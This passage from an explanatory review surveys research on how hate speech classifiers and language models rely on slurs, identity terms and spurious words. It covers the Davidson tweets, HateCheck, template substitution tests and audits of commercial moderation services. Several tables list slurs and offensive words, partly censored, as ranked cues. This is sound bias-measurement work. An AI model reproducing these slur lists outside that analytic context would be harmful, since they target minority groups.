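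The paper is less clear about whether BERT was trained on the reduced tweets. Ethayarajh and colleagues describe the removal as "post hoc", which could mean that they tested a model trained on full tweets. The reduced tweets would then be unlike its training text, the same problem as with BERT on scrambled sentences. However, the instructions published with their code say to train a new model on each altered version of a dataset, and the paper describes its other ablations in the same way, so they probably retrained BERT here too. If they did not, 0.490 is likely to be an underestimate, because usable information depends on the best model in the family, and a model trained on the reduced tweets should predict labels from them better.

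### Removing one word at a time

To find influential words without choosing them in advance, Ethayarajh and colleagues removed single words from the held-out tweets. Training a new model for each word would have taken too long, so here they used the original model throughout. For each word t and class C, they took the tweets in C that contained t and calculated

score(t, C) = average of [ log₂ g′[x](y) − log₂ g′[x without t](y) ]

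A score of 1 means that removing the word typically halves the probability of the correct label. These were the five highest scores for each class:

| Hate speech | Offensive | Neither |
|---|---|---|
| Long form of the f-slur, plural (3.84) | "r-tards" (2.82) | "lame" (4.43) |
| Short form of the f-slur (3.73) | "n-gs" (2.72) | "clothes" (0.65) |
| Long form of the f-slur, singular (3.66) | "n-gro" (2.49) | "dog" (0.62) |
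| A slur for Black people, plural (3.53) | "n-g" (2.41) | "cat" (0.54) |
| N-word ending in "-er", plural (3.27) | "c-nts" (2.37) | "iDntWearCondoms" (0.52) |

A fall of 3.84 bits divides a probability by about 14. If BERT had given a tweet a 0.8 probability of being hate speech, removing that one slur would lower it to about 0.06, roughly its estimate without the tweet's text. This suggests that slurs do more than separate rude tweets from polite ones. For the "neither" class, no word except "lame" matters much, which is consistent with BERT identifying harmless tweets largely by the absence of offensive words.

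Each score is an average over the tweets that contain the word, so it doesn't reflect how common the word is. "iDntWearCondoms", for example, looks like a username and may come from a single tweet. A very common word can also score low if it tends to appear with other words that are evidence for the same label. The n-word ending in "-a" is not among the ten highest-scoring words for offensive tweets, although its plural is one of the most familiar words in the dataset and the paper discusses such in-group forms as signs of the "offensive" label.

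"Queer" is among the ten highest-scoring words for both hate speech (3.16) and offensive tweets (2.21), so BERT evidently doesn't use it as evidence for one label over the other. Without the word, BERT may classify tweets of both kinds as harmless.

Ethayarajh and colleagues also tested whether the 50 words matter only because they make a tweet sound negative. They used an automatic tool to classify each tweet as positive, neutral or negative, and gave BERT this sentiment label with and without the offensive words. The gain from adding the words is their conditional usable information:

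I(words → Y | sentiment) = H(Y | sentiment) − H(Y | sentiment and words)

The result was 0.482 bits, almost the same as the 0.490 bits the words provide without the sentiment label. They concluded that the words' predictive power does not come from sentiment. But they did not report how well sentiment alone predicted the labels. If the tool classified the sentiment of these tweets poorly, conditioning on its output would have changed little even if the words' predictive power did come from sentiment.

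### Other models and thresholds

Zhang, Behzad and colleagues (2024), in *Data Checklist*, repeated the sufficiency test on the Davidson data with DistilGPT2, a small language model, and a set of hand-picked offensive words. The full tweets contained 0.649 bits, and the words alone contained 0.563, or 87% of that amount. These bits are not directly comparable with BERT's, because Zhang and colleagues had the model write out the label as text and averaged over its pieces. Still, the share rose from 68% to 87% on the same dataset, so it depends on more than the tweets. A weaker model may get less from context and so depend more on vocabulary.

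Zhang and colleagues turned such comparisons into a set of pass-or-fail tests. Four quantities matter here:

| Quantity | What it measures | Both phrases give the label away | Only the combination does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information in the listed words | Whether the words are of any use | 0.81 | 0.31 |
| Information in the rest of the text | Whether the rest is of any use | 0.81 | 0.31 |
| What the full text adds to the listed words | Whether the words are insufficient | 0 | 0.50 |
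| What the full text adds to the rest | Whether the words are necessary | 0 | 0.50 |

The last two columns apply the tests to "muppet" in the two invented datasets. Under these stricter definitions, the listed words are sufficient only if the full text adds practically no further information.

Deciding whether the full tweets add "practically nothing" to the offensive words requires a threshold. For DistilGPT2, the offensive words in the Davidson data count as insufficient at 0.01 bits but sufficient at 0.1 bits. For BERT, the full tweets added 0.234 bits to the words, so the words would be insufficient at either threshold. Zhang and colleagues consider the higher threshold reasonable for anyone who doesn't want one feature to dominate. They want the words to have some predictive power, since swearing should help to identify some hate speech, but they object to almost all of the usable information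 being in those words.

The same tests gave a better result on a chatbot training dataset in which crowd workers had compared pairs of replies for harmlessness. Zhang and colleagues found that a list of 1,383 profane words helped predict which reply people preferred but was not sufficient on its own. If the list had not helped, the dataset might have lacked an important kind of harmful speech.

Researchers can also use pointwise scores to choose which examples to leave out of training. In the chatbot data, Zhang and colleagues dropped the pairs with negative scores, about 18% of the total. A language model trained on the rest ranked the preferred reply higher 64.6% of the time, compared with 60.4% when trained on all the pairs and 60.7% after a random cut of the same size. *Quality over Quantity* (2025) instead removed the highest-scoring examples from Chinese sentence-pair data, where words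 such as "not" often reveal the label. Removing 10% to 20% of them lowered accuracy by only 2 to 3 points.

Neither experiment used hate speech labels, and the second method would need care with the Davidson data. A hate speech tweet in that dataset can score up to 4.1 bits because the class is rare, while an offensive tweet can score at most about 0.37 bits, even if BERT gives its label a probability of 1. Removing the highest-scoring tweets would therefore remove mostly hate speech and harmless tweets, and leave the offensive tweets whose label depends on a swear word.

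### Separating slurs from identity terms and stray words

A single list of offensive words mixes different kinds of evidence and leaves out harmless words that also predict the label. In *Features or Spurious Artifacts?*, Ramponi and Tonelli (2022) classified word cues by whether they are authentic or spurious and by whether they refer to minorities. They called a cue authentic if it might itself convey hatred or profanity, or often occurs in hateful contexts, and spurious if nobody would expect it to predict hate speech.

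| | Refers to a minority | Does not |
|---|---|---|
| Authentic | Slurs, including reclaimed ones | Swear words, "kill", "idiots" |
| Spurious | "muslim", "women", "gay" | "people", "streets", "RT" |

"RT" only marks a retweet, so it is a clear artefact. A BERT classifier flagged the post "I'm mad at this" as hateful when it began with "RT" and a username. It also flagged "what have jews done to you?"

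They used four datasets, from Twitter (the Founta collection), Reddit, Gab (a social network with little moderation) and Stormfront (a white supremacist forum). They chose datasets whose creators had tried to avoid the biases of keyword searches, and they removed duplicate posts because a message copied many times can turn any of its words into a cue. Between 5% and 11% of the posts in each dataset were hateful.

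They used pointwise mutual information to measure how strongly each token (a word or piece of a word, as split by BERT) was associated with hateful posts on each platform. The strongest cues differed by platform, with race prominent on Stormfront and religion on Gab. Averaging the scores across platforms lowered the ranking of platform-specific tokens such as "RT". Two annotators then sorted the 200 highest-scoring tokens, with five example posts for each. Their chance-corrected agreement was 0.69, and 0.83 after discussion.

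The final lists had 40 spurious tokens that refer to identity and 82 that do not. Some of the choices are debatable, such as including "genocide", "racism" and "ho" in the second list, when Ethayarajh and colleagues had put them on their list of offensive words. Classifying tokens is difficult partly because many are fragments. The token "homo", for example, can be an insult or the start of "homophobia". However precisely one measures the association, people still have to judge which evidence is authentic and which is spurious.

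### What happens when training hides the cues

Ramponi and Tonelli then fine-tuned BERT on each platform's posts with the spurious tokens either deleted or replaced by a placeholder (masking). They left the test posts unchanged. This differs from the sufficiency and necessity tests because the words are still in the posts the trained model classifies, but the model could not learn from that dataset which label they go with.

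They also tried a method that involves no word list, which was to train only on the third of posts about which BERT's predictions had fluctuated most. They tested each model on its own platform and on the other three. The false positive rate in this table covers only harmless posts that contain one of the 40 identity tokens:

| Training data | Own platform: F1 | Own platform: false positives | Other platforms: F1 | Other platforms: false positives |
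|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 73.6 | 17.4% | 64.0 | 23.6% |
| Most ambiguous third only | 71.5 | 18.5% | 62.9 | 26.0% |
| Other spurious tokens deleted | 72.7 | 18.0% | 63.9 | 25.6% |
| Other spurious tokens masked | 72.8 | 16.5% | 63.9 | 23.2% |
| Identity tokens deleted | 72.0 | 13.3% | 62.6 | 17.2% |
| Identity tokens masked | 72.3 | 9.1% | 62.0 | 11.8% |

Masking the identity tokens halved the false positives on average, and lowered them in all 16 combinations of training and test platform. The model trained on Twitter had wrongly flagged 40.2% of the harmless Stormfront posts that contained identity tokens, and masking cut this to 11.6%. Deleting the tokens helped less, and raised the false positives in two of the 16 combinations. Ramponi and Tonelli suggest that when a word is deleted, BERT learns to associate the neighbouring words with hatred instead. With masking, it can associate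 hatred with the placeholder, which never appears in a test post.

Despite this gain, masking the identity tokens lowered F1 in 14 of the 16 combinations, by 1.3 points on average on the same platform and 2.0 on others. The largest loss was from 69.6 to 63.5, for a model trained on Reddit and tested on Stormfront. The losses on other platforms suggest that identity terms are not merely an accident of one dataset. Attacks on a group usually name it, so a model that has learned nothing about these names from its training data loses real evidence too. It may also flag fewer posts that mention minorities, which would lower the false positives but miss more attacks. The published results don't count missed attacks on these groups separately.

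Hiding the other spurious tokens made almost no difference on average. This does not show that they are harmless, because many of the 82 were endings such as "-s" and "-ing", and averaging across platforms had already reduced the weight of cues specific to one platform. Ramponi and Tonelli recommend that anyone who releases a dataset publish its strongest cues, the method used to find them, and the definition of each label.

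### Necessity and sufficiency in a single sentence

An identity term can be valid evidence for a label without being enough on its own. Balkır, Nejadgholi and colleagues (2022), in *Necessity and Sufficiency for Explaining Text Classifiers*, illustrate this with the sentence "I hate women". A good classifier's hate speech label for this sentence should depend on the word "women", since "I hate oranges" is not hate speech, but the classifier should not flag a sentence just because it mentions women. In their terms, "women" should have high necessity and low sufficiency for that prediction.

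They estimated both necessity and sufficiency by rewriting parts of a sentence many times. To measure necessity, they replaced the word, sometimes along with others, and recorded how often the classifier stopped calling the sentence hateful. To measure sufficiency, they kept the word, replaced others, and recorded how often the classifier still called the sentence hateful, adjusted for its usual rate of doing so. They made about 100 rewrites of each kind for each word. In the necessity estimate, rewrites that changed fewer words counted more.

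A version of GPT-2 trained only on harmless posts wrote the replacements, which made the text less strange than text with words missing. For example, "I hate women" became "I hate surprises". If the training data had included hateful posts, the model might have written something hateful in response to the word "Muslims", and a classifier that rightly flagged the result would have seemed to react to "Muslims" alone.

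They applied the method to six BERT classifiers, trained on three datasets with either hate speech or any abuse as the positive label. The input sentences expressed open hatred of women or Muslims and came from HateCheck, a set of short handwritten tests. They compared the scores with how often each classifier flagged neutral or friendly sentences about the same group, such as "I love Muslims".

| Training data and label | "women": necessity | "women": sufficiency | Friendly or neutral sentences flagged | "Muslims": necessity | "Muslims": sufficiency | Friendly or neutral sentences flagged |
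|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Founta, hate | 0.82 | 0.29 | 2% | 0.89 | 0.81 | 78% |
| Founta, abuse | 0.54 | 0.34 | 2% | 0.65 | 0.82 | 78% |
| Davidson, hate | 0.58 | 0.21 | 2% | 0.91 | 0.74 | 78% |
| Davidson, abuse | 0.82 | 0.43 | 31% | 0.83 | 0.41 | 22% |
| Reddit, hate | 0.96 | 0.71 | 36% | 0.97 | 0.88 | 82% |
| Reddit, abuse | 0.82 | 0.64 | 42% | 0.82 | 0.88 | 96% |

The classifiers with high sufficiency for "Muslims" flagged at least 78% of harmless sentences about Muslims, while the one with low sufficiency flagged 22%. Sufficiency corresponds less closely to the share of harmless sentences flagged when different groups are compared. A classifier with a sufficiency of 0.71 for "women" flagged 36% of harmless sentences about women, while one with 0.74 for "Muslims" flagged 78% of those about Muslims.

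For the classifier trained on Founta's hate speech label, the necessity of "disgust" was 0.96 in "These women disgust me so much" but only 0.2 when the sentence was about Muslims. Flagging the sentence about women depended on the hostile verb, while the classifier usually flagged the one about Muslims whatever the verb was.

Low necessity was associated with a different error, flagging sentences that attacked only objects, such as one about cauliflower. The classifier trained on Founta's abuse label had the lowest average necessity for the two identity terms and flagged 37% of these sentences. It also flagged 72% of insults to individuals, but that is hardly a mistake for a classifier trained to find any abuse. The classifier trained on the Reddit hate label had the highest necessity and flagged no sentences of either kind.

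Tools that give each word a single importance score can miss these differences. LIME, the tool that Pham and colleagues used on film reviews, gave "Muslims" an average importance of about zero for the classifier trained on Davidson's hate label, but that classifier flagged 78% of harmless sentences about Muslims. SHAP, another such tool, gave the word nearly equal importance in the abuse classifiers trained on Founta and Davidson (0.39 and 0.37), although the first flagged 78% of those sentences and the second 22%.

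The scores still depend on what replaces the words. When Balkır and colleagues used a mask token instead of written replacements, the sufficiency scores hardly changed, but the necessity of "women" for the Founta abuse classifier fell from 0.54 to 0.19. The ranking of the classifiers stayed broadly the same, so comparisons between classifiers are more reliable than any single score.

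## Changing only the identity term

A substitution test is simpler than the repeated rewriting that Balkır and colleagues used, because it makes only one change. The experimenter replaces the name of one social group in a sentence with the name of another and checks whether the classifier's verdict or score changes. In *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness*, Garg, Perot and colleagues (2018) report that their classifier of rude comments gave "Some people are gay" a 98% probability of being toxic and "Some people are straight" a probability of 2%. The sentences differ only in the identity term, so that term must account for the whole gap.

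Changing only the identity term is a counterfactual edit, a minimal change that alters one property of a text and is meant to preserve the rest. Researchers usually make these edits in bulk with a template, which is a sentence with a slot for the identity term.

### Why error rates by group are not enough

An easier way to look for bias is to compare the classifier's error rates on real posts about each group, but these rates can differ even when the classifier ignores which group is named. Suppose a classifier wrongly flags half of all harmless posts that quote an insult, and no other harmless posts. A test set has 100 harmless posts about Muslims, 40 of which quote an insult to object to it, and 100 about Lutherans, 10 of which do. The false positive rate is 20% for Muslims and 5% for Lutherans, but swapping the two names in every post would not change any of the classifier's decisions.

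Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025) note in *Lost in Moderation* that comparing error rates by group assumes that the labels are right and that the posts about each group are equally difficult to classify. A substitution test avoids the second assumption because it uses the same sentences for every group. It also depends less on the labels, since the experimenter needs them only to decide which verdict is wrong when two conflict.

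Equal error rates can also hide a dependence on identity terms. Garg and colleagues point out that two names may occur in entirely different contexts. A classifier could label every sentence in the data correctly, and so have the same error rate for both groups, but change its label when one name replaces the other in a sentence.

A poor classifier can still pass a substitution test. For example, one that labels every post harmless gives the same label whichever identity term appears, so the test should be used alongside an ordinary measure of accuracy.

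### Templates and Wikipedia comments

In *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification* (2017), Dixon, Li and colleagues at Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary, built their template test to investigate the classifier that had misjudged "I am a gay man". They had trained the classifier on 127,820 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages. Human raters had labelled a comment toxic if it was rude, disrespectful or unreasonable enough to make someone leave the discussion.

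They counted how often identity terms appeared in the toxic comments and in all comments. About 9.6% of the comments in their test set were toxic, and from this one can estimate how often a comment with each term was toxic:

| Term | Share of toxic comments with the term | Share of all comments with the term | Estimated share of comments with the term that are toxic |
|---|---|---|---|
| "gay" | 3% | 0.5% | 58% |
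| "queer" | 0.30% | 0.06% | 48% |
| "homosexual" | 0.80% | 0.20% | 38% |
| "muslim" | 0.20% | 0.10% | 19% |
| "black" | 0.70% | 0.60% | 11% |
| "atheist" | 0.09% | 0.10% | 9% |

The estimates are rough because the published shares are rounded, but a classifier that labeled every comment containing "gay" as toxic would apparently have been right about most of them.

For the test, Dixon and colleagues put about 50 identity terms into harmless templates, such as "I am a [identity] person, ask me anything", and toxic ones, such as "[identity] people are gross and universally terrible". This produced 77,000 sentences, half of them toxic. They calculated the false positive rate for each term and added up its distances from the overall rate:

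false positive equality difference = sum over all terms t of |FPR − FPR(t)|

The result is zero if the classifier makes equally many false positives for every term. A second sum does the same for false negatives.

They then tried to repair the training data by adding 4,620 passages from Wikipedia articles that contained the most affected terms. They assumed these passages were non-toxic, and a check of 1,000 found that 99.5% were. Short comments were more often toxic than long ones, so they added enough passages at each length to bring each term's toxic share down to the normal level. For a control model, they added 4,620 randomly chosen passages instead. They trained each version ten times.

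With the targeted passages, the false positive difference fell by 29% and the false negative difference fell by 16%. With the random passages, the false positive difference rose by 5%. Only these relative changes are informative, because the published sums seem to pool the ten training runs. On ordinary comments, the classifier still scored toxic comments above harmless ones almost exactly as well as before. Since random passages did not help, the improvement must have come from weakening the link between the terms and the label. This is good evidence that the skewed data had caused part of the fault, but more than two thirds of the variation between terms remained.

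A follow-up, *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias* (2019), kept the templates and added nearly two million human-labelled comments, 450,000 of them annotated with the identities they mention. Real comments are a more natural test, but unlike templates, they don't control for people writing different things about different groups.

### Swaps that change the meaning

A substitution test assumes that both versions of a sentence should receive the same label. Garg and colleagues give "That's so gay" and "That's so straight" as a pair that should not, because only the first uses a common insult. They call such pairs asymmetric counterfactuals.

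They expected fewer of these pairs among harmless comments. An attack that relies on a stereotype about one group may become merely odd when it names another, but a harmless comment seldom becomes abusive. They therefore analysed harmless and toxic comments separately and concentrated on the harmless ones. Their measure is the average change in the classifier's score f when other identity terms replace the original:

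gap(x) = average over all swapped versions x′ of |f(x) − f(x′)|

For "Some people are gay", with "straight" as the only replacement, the gap is 0.96.

The simplest remedy they tested was to replace every identity term with the same placeholder, much as Ramponi and Tonelli later did in training data. A classifier given only the placeholder automatically passes the test for any term on the list. But it also has to treat "That's so gay" and "That's so straight" alike, and related words, such as "church" or "temple", can still affect its output.

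### HateCheck

In *HateCheck*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2020) combined templates with tests of other abilities. They listed 59 things a hate speech classifier should be able to do, based on earlier research and interviews with 21 employees of organisations that mostly monitor and report online hate. They kept 29 that they could test with short sentences that had a clear correct label. Eighteen of the tests contain hateful sentences. The other 11 contain non-hateful sentences that resemble hateful ones, such as "I love immigrants", which differs by one word from "I hate immigrants".

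Most of the sentences come from templates, with slots for terms that refer to women, trans people, gay people, Black people, disabled people, Muslims and immigrants. Five annotators labelled each of the 3,901 sentences. Röttger and colleagues removed every sentence that fewer than four annotators gave the intended label, along with all other sentences from the same templates. That left 3,728 sentences, 69% of them hateful.

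They tested four systems around the end of 2020. Two were BERT classifiers, trained to separate hate speech from everything else in the Davidson and Founta data. The others were commercial products, Jigsaw's Perspective and Two Hat's SiftNinja. These are some of their accuracies in per cent:

| Test | Correct label | BERT (Davidson) | BERT (Founta) | Perspective | SiftNinja |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
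| Hate with a slur | Hateful | 60.4 | 41.0 | 66.0 | 50.0 |
| Reclaimed slurs | Not hateful | 39.5 | 33.3 | 28.4 | 18.5 |
| Hate with profanity | Hateful | 82.9 | 72.9 | 100.0 | 1.4 |
| Harmless profanity | Not hateful | 99.0 | 100.0 | 98.0 | 100.0 |
| Negated hate ("No [group] deserves to die") | Not hateful | 12.8 | 12.0 | 3.8 | 96.2 |
| Objections that quote hate | Not hateful | 26.6 | 32.9 | 15.6 | 79.8 |
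| Neutral statements about a group | Not hateful | 20.6 | 58.7 | 84.1 | 100.0 |
| Positive statements about a group | Not hateful | 21.7 | 52.9 | 54.0 | 100.0 |
| All 29 tests | – | 63.2 | 60.2 | 76.6 | 33.2 |

A classifier that always answered "hateful" would have scored 69%, more than either BERT classifier. SiftNinja made no mistakes on neutral and positive statements about groups, but it flagged very little and recognised only 9% of all hateful sentences.

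All four systems accepted nearly all harmless profanity, and all but SiftNinja also recognised most hate that contained profanity. But slurs did mislead the systems, and so did hateful phrases in sentences that rejected those phrases. Perspective wrongly flagged 84% of the counter-speech (replies that oppose hateful posts) that quoted hate.

The results for individual slurs follow the training labels closely. The classifier trained on the Davidson data labelled as not hateful 89.5% of the reclaimed uses of the n-word ending in "-a" and all of the reclaimed uses of "b-tch", but none of "queer" or the f-slur. Davidson's annotators often labelled tweets containing the first two words as offensive rather than hateful, and Röttger and colleagues merged "offensive" into "not hateful". The classifier probably learned that these two words do not count as hate speech, rather than how to recognise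 a friendly use. The classifier trained on the Founta data flagged every reclaimed use of that form of the n-word as hateful.

Because 421 sentences for each group come from the same templates, Röttger and colleagues could also compare groups fairly:

| Group named | BERT (Davidson) | BERT (Founta) | Perspective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 34.9% | 52.3% | 80.5% |
| Disabled people | 71.0% | 37.1% | 79.8% |
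| Immigrants | 70.5% | 58.9% | 80.5% |
| Muslims | 72.2% | 73.6% | 79.6% |
| Gay people | 73.9% | 74.3% | 80.8% |

Only 96 of the 421 sentences are not hateful, so a classifier that never flagged anything about women would score 23% on the first row. The classifier trained on the Davidson data did not score much higher, which also matches how lenient Davidson's annotators were towards sexist words.

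Röttger and colleagues warn that a good score on one of their tests shows only that a classifier lacks a particular weakness. *Multilingual HateCheck* (2022), which covers ten languages, leaves out tests for reclaimed slurs and for harmless words that look like slurs, because most of those languages have no direct equivalents.

### Excess error in four language models

Wang and Song (2026), in *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, gave the HateCheck sentences to four general-purpose language models in September 2026. They asked each model to label every sentence hateful or non-hateful and give a short reason, at first without defining hate speech. Balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on hateful and non-hateful sentences, was between 0.953 and 0.966. Perspective's balanced accuracy, calculated from the 2020 results, was 0.69.

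Wang and Song then compared the groups on the 421 templates that exist in identical form for all seven. For each model they calculated

excess(g) = average over templates t of [ e(t, g) − (sum of e(t, h) over the other six groups h) / 6 ]

Here e(t, g) is 1 if the model misclassifies template t when the template names group g, and 0 otherwise. They applied the formula separately to the 325 hateful templates, where errors are missed attacks, and to the 96 others, where errors are false positives.

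One of the hateful templates is "I really can't stand [group] like you." A model called Hy4 missed it for women and recognised it for the other six groups. The template's contribution to the average is

women: 1 − 0/6 = 1

each other group: 0 − 1/6 = −0.17

If Hy4 had missed all seven versions, every group would have received 1 − 6/6 = 0. A sentence that is equally difficult for every group therefore doesn't affect the result.

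| Model | Balanced accuracy | Hateful templates with mixed verdicts | Excess misses for women, in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Flash | 0.966 | 6.2% | 4.4 | 2.3 to 6.6 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 0.965 | 2.2% | 1.6 | 0.4 to 3.1 |
| Hy4 Preview | 0.959 | 10.5% | 8.3 | 5.4 to 11.2 |
| MiniMax M3.1 Flash | 0.953 | 0.9% | 0.6 | −0.1 to 1.5 |

Hy4 missed 32 hateful statements about women, or roughly one in ten, compared with an average of one or two in a hundred for the other groups. Its miss rate for attacks on immigrants was 2.9 points higher than for the same attacks on others. No model clearly missed more attacks on any other group. Overall accuracy did not predict the size of the gap, since the model with the lowest balanced accuracy had the smallest differences between groups.

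The intervals may be slightly too narrow because the calculation treats each template as separate evidence. Nine of the 32 statements were misspelled versions of other sentences in the test, and Hy4 tended to miss a sentence and its misspelled version together.

GLM also wrongly flagged 10.4% of the non-hateful statements about Black people, compared with at most 3.6% of those about any other group. When Wang and Song compared only identical templates, the excess fell to 3.6 points, or three or four sentences out of 96. Eight of GLM's 13 false positives for Black people involved reclaimed slurs, which HateCheck tests only for some groups. Speakers who use these words have reason to object to such errors, but the errors do not show that GLM reacts to the word "Black".

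The main error has reversed since Dixon and colleagues' experiment, in which the classifier flagged harmless sentences because they contained certain group names. These four models show little of that error on identical templates, and the clearest remaining effect is that two of them miss more abuse of women. The BERT classifier trained on the Davidson data already had this second fault in a far more severe form. Testing only for false alarms would now miss the larger problem.

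### The reasons the models gave

Wang and Song compared the reason a model gave for each missed attack with its reasons when the same template named other groups. They classified the reasons with fixed text patterns. Hy4 missed attacks on women in 30 templates. In 22 of these, its reason denied an attack on a group or called the remark personal, but it judged the same template correctly for at least one other group and gave a reason that mentioned a protected group or characteristic. The same contrast appeared in nine of 16 templates for DeepSeek and four of six for GLM.

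Hy4 described "I really can't stand women like you" as "personal dislike toward a specific individual based on gender", but described the version about trans people as strong aversion to the whole group.

Some contrast of this sort was inevitable, because a model that labels a sentence non-hateful has to justify the label, and the obvious justification is that the sentence does not attack a protected group. The prompt also listed the label before the reason, so the models may have chosen the label first. Stated reasons can also omit what changed an answer. *Walk the Talk?* (2025) reports a question on which the genders and social identities of the people described strongly affected GPT-4o's answers, although its explanations never mentioned either as an influence. Wang and Song therefore treat the reasons as the criteria a model states, not as the mechanism behind its labels.

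The reasons do raise the question of whether the swapped sentences are equivalent. "That woman" is an ordinary way to refer to someone, whereas "that trans person" draws attention to a trait the speaker could have left out. GLM treated a threat to murder "that woman" as exaggerated frustration with an individual, and the same threat against "that trans person" as hate speech. A human reader might also infer different motives, which would make this an asymmetric pair of the kind Garg and colleagues described. That asymmetry doesn't explain why Hy4 also missed "Women are just so sickening". For every sentence in the test, at least four of HateCheck's five annotators had agreed with the label.

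Wang and Song repeated the test with a prompt that included HateCheck's definition, which lists sex as a protected characteristic, to see whether this would remove the gap. The excess for women fell from 8.3 to 6.7 points for Hy4, from 4.4 to 2.6 for DeepSeek and from 1.6 to 1.5 for GLM, but none of these changes was statistically significant. The definition clearly did not close the gap, although the experiment was too small to rule out a smaller reduction.

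Part of Hy4's apparent improvement comes from new errors on immigrants. Hy4 missed 13 attacks on immigrants that it had previously recognised, on the grounds that the definition, which mentions national origin, does not list immigrants. Thirteen misses in 325 templates add four percentage points to the error rate for immigrants. Excess error for women is the error rate for women minus the average for the other six groups, so it falls by a sixth of four points, or about 0.7, even if the model recognises no more abuse of women than before.

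### Errors that do not depend on the group

All four models misclassified the same 26 HateCheck sentences. Wang and Song would have expected about three such sentences if the models' errors had been independent within each kind of test. All four models labeled 24 of the 26 as hate speech, but HateCheck does not, because the target is an individual or something other than a protected group, as in "You are human garbage."

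The models had no definition to work from in this part of the experiment, so the disagreement is mostly about what the label means. But the disagreement also makes the reasons for missing abuse of women look stranger. The models labelled as hateful some insults that mentioned no group, yet three of them excused insults that named women because the insults were personal.

A substitution test cannot detect an error that affects every group equally. MiniMax wrongly flagged 27 of the 173 sentences that quote hate to condemn it. The errors were spread evenly over the groups, so they hardly affected its excess error. HateCheck reveals them only because it has a separate test for such quotations.

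### Audits of commercial moderation services

Wang and Song's finding about false positives does not extend to the dedicated moderation services that Hartmann and colleagues audited in 2024. They sent about five million queries to services from Amazon, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Jigsaw. For the substitution test, they paired each of 34 terms for minorities and women with a term for a dominant group.

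Hartmann and colleagues took their method from *Perturbation Sensitivity Analysis to Detect Unintended Model Biases* (2019), which shows that even celebrities' names can change a score. In its example, "I hate Justin Timberlake" received a toxicity score of 0.90 and "I hate Rihanna" received 0.69. Hartmann and colleagues subtracted the hate speech score of the sentence with the minority term from its score with the dominant term, so a negative result means that the sentence scored higher with the minority term. They made 25,738 sentence pairs from Dixon and colleagues' templates and 9,190 from real posts in the HateXplain dataset.

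Terms for LGBTQIA+ people raised the scores in every service and in both sets of sentences. For "gay", the average difference was −0.24 on a scale from 0 to 1. Amazon's service reacted most strongly to terms for Muslims and Jews, but only in sentences that were not hateful. An identity term can add little when the rest of the sentence already pushes the score close to 1. Terms for Latino people usually lowered the score. OpenAI's service appeared the least biased.

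Hartmann and colleagues also found that HateXplain's annotators had labelled as hate speech 85% of the sentences containing one of the neutral minority terms. The services' training data may be skewed in the same way, which could cause such reactions.

Error rates and swaps gave different results for Google's service. On ToxiGen, a dataset of mostly implicit, machine-written hate speech, it flagged 385 of 400 sentences about Jewish people, although only 200 were toxic. It also had very high false positive rates for sentences about Muslims, but replacing terms for Muslims barely changed its scores. Hartmann and colleagues suggest that it may have reacted to related words, such as "Islam", which their swaps left in place. Because the service flagged so many sentences, there was also little room for a swap to raise their scores.

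The same audit found that the services also missed abuse when it was less explicit. In the ToxiGen sample, they missed between 33% (OpenAI) and 75% (Perspective) of the hateful sentences, though there are some doubts about that dataset's labels. Hartmann and colleagues attribute both errors to the services' reliance on identity terms, which leads them to flag harmless text containing those terms and miss hateful text without them.

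Fasching and Lelkes (2025), in *Model-Dependent Moderation*, compared seven systems, including moderation services from OpenAI and Mistral, Perspective, and general models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, since replaced by newer versions. They combined the names of 125 groups with stock phrases to make over 1.3 million sentences. The seven systems' average scores had a standard deviation above 0.2 for 98 of the groups. For attacks on "woke people", the average score ranged from 0.417 for OpenAI's moderation service to 0.943 for Mistral's.

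These gaps are hard to interpret because the systems' scores measure different things. The moderation services' scores represent confidence that a text breaks a rule, while Fasching and Lelkes asked the general models to rate hate speech from 1 to 10. OpenAI's service flagged texts that scored above about 0.40, and Mistral's flagged those above about 0.63. Differences between groups within a single system are easier to compare. In the general models, the score at which a text received a "hate speech" verdict also varied with the group. In a separate check, each general model gave very similar answers to ten different prompts, so these patterns were not caused by the choice of one prompt.

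The positive sentences in the same dataset help show whether a system is reacting to a group's name or to what the sentence says about the group. Most systems gave positive sentences without slurs an average score below 0.02, but Perspective and Mistral's service averaged around 0.1. Mistral's service scored praise of white nationalists above 0.99, while OpenAI's scored it at 0.02. When the sentences praised Black people but named them with a slur, Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave scores between 0.855 and 0.998, and OpenAI's service gave scores between 0.018 and 0.142. Fasching and Lelkes regard these sentences as implicit hate speech, so here the low scores may be the mistakes. Praise that uses a slur for a group can hardly be sincere unless the speaker belongs to the group.

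### Artificial sentences and public tests

Fixed phrases don't fit all groups equally well. Fasching and Lelkes' phrases include "need to go back to where they came from", which is a familiar attack on immigrants but makes little sense about college students or Lutherans, so a lower score for students may be correct. With 125 groups, including political movements and hate groups, many of the swaps must be asymmetric. HateCheck is less likely to have this problem because it uses human checks and fewer groups, but it also covers less.

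HateCheck's sentences are also short and tidy, averaging about nine words. They come without the earlier messages or the speaker's identity, which may be all that distinguishes a reclaimed slur from an insult. An excess of 8.3 points on these templates therefore doesn't measure how much more abuse of women Hy4 would miss on a real platform, where attacks on women use different words from attacks on immigrants. Swapping names in real posts is more realistic, but Hartmann and colleagues found that the effect then varied more with the surrounding text.

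Another difficulty is that Röttger and colleagues published all their sentences and labels, so any recent language model may have seen them in training. Hartmann and colleagues noticed a possible sign of the same problem in Perspective. It separated toxic from harmless comments almost perfectly on Civil Comments, a dataset published by Perspective's maker, but did much worse on the other three datasets.

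If the models Wang and Song tested had memorised HateCheck, their balanced accuracy would be too high. Memorisation would not easily explain the gap for women, because the correct label is the same for all seven groups, so a model that had memorised the labels would also get the sentences about women right. Memorisation is more likely to have hidden part of the gap. All four models come from Chinese companies, and Wang and Song used only one basic prompt, with and without the definition, so their results don't show how common the gap is in other language models.

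## Finding unknown cues and checking that the model uses them

A test that swaps identity terms in a template covers only the terms the experimenter listed, and the result of a test that keeps 50 offensive words depends on who chose them. Neither test can reveal a cue that the experimenter did not think of.

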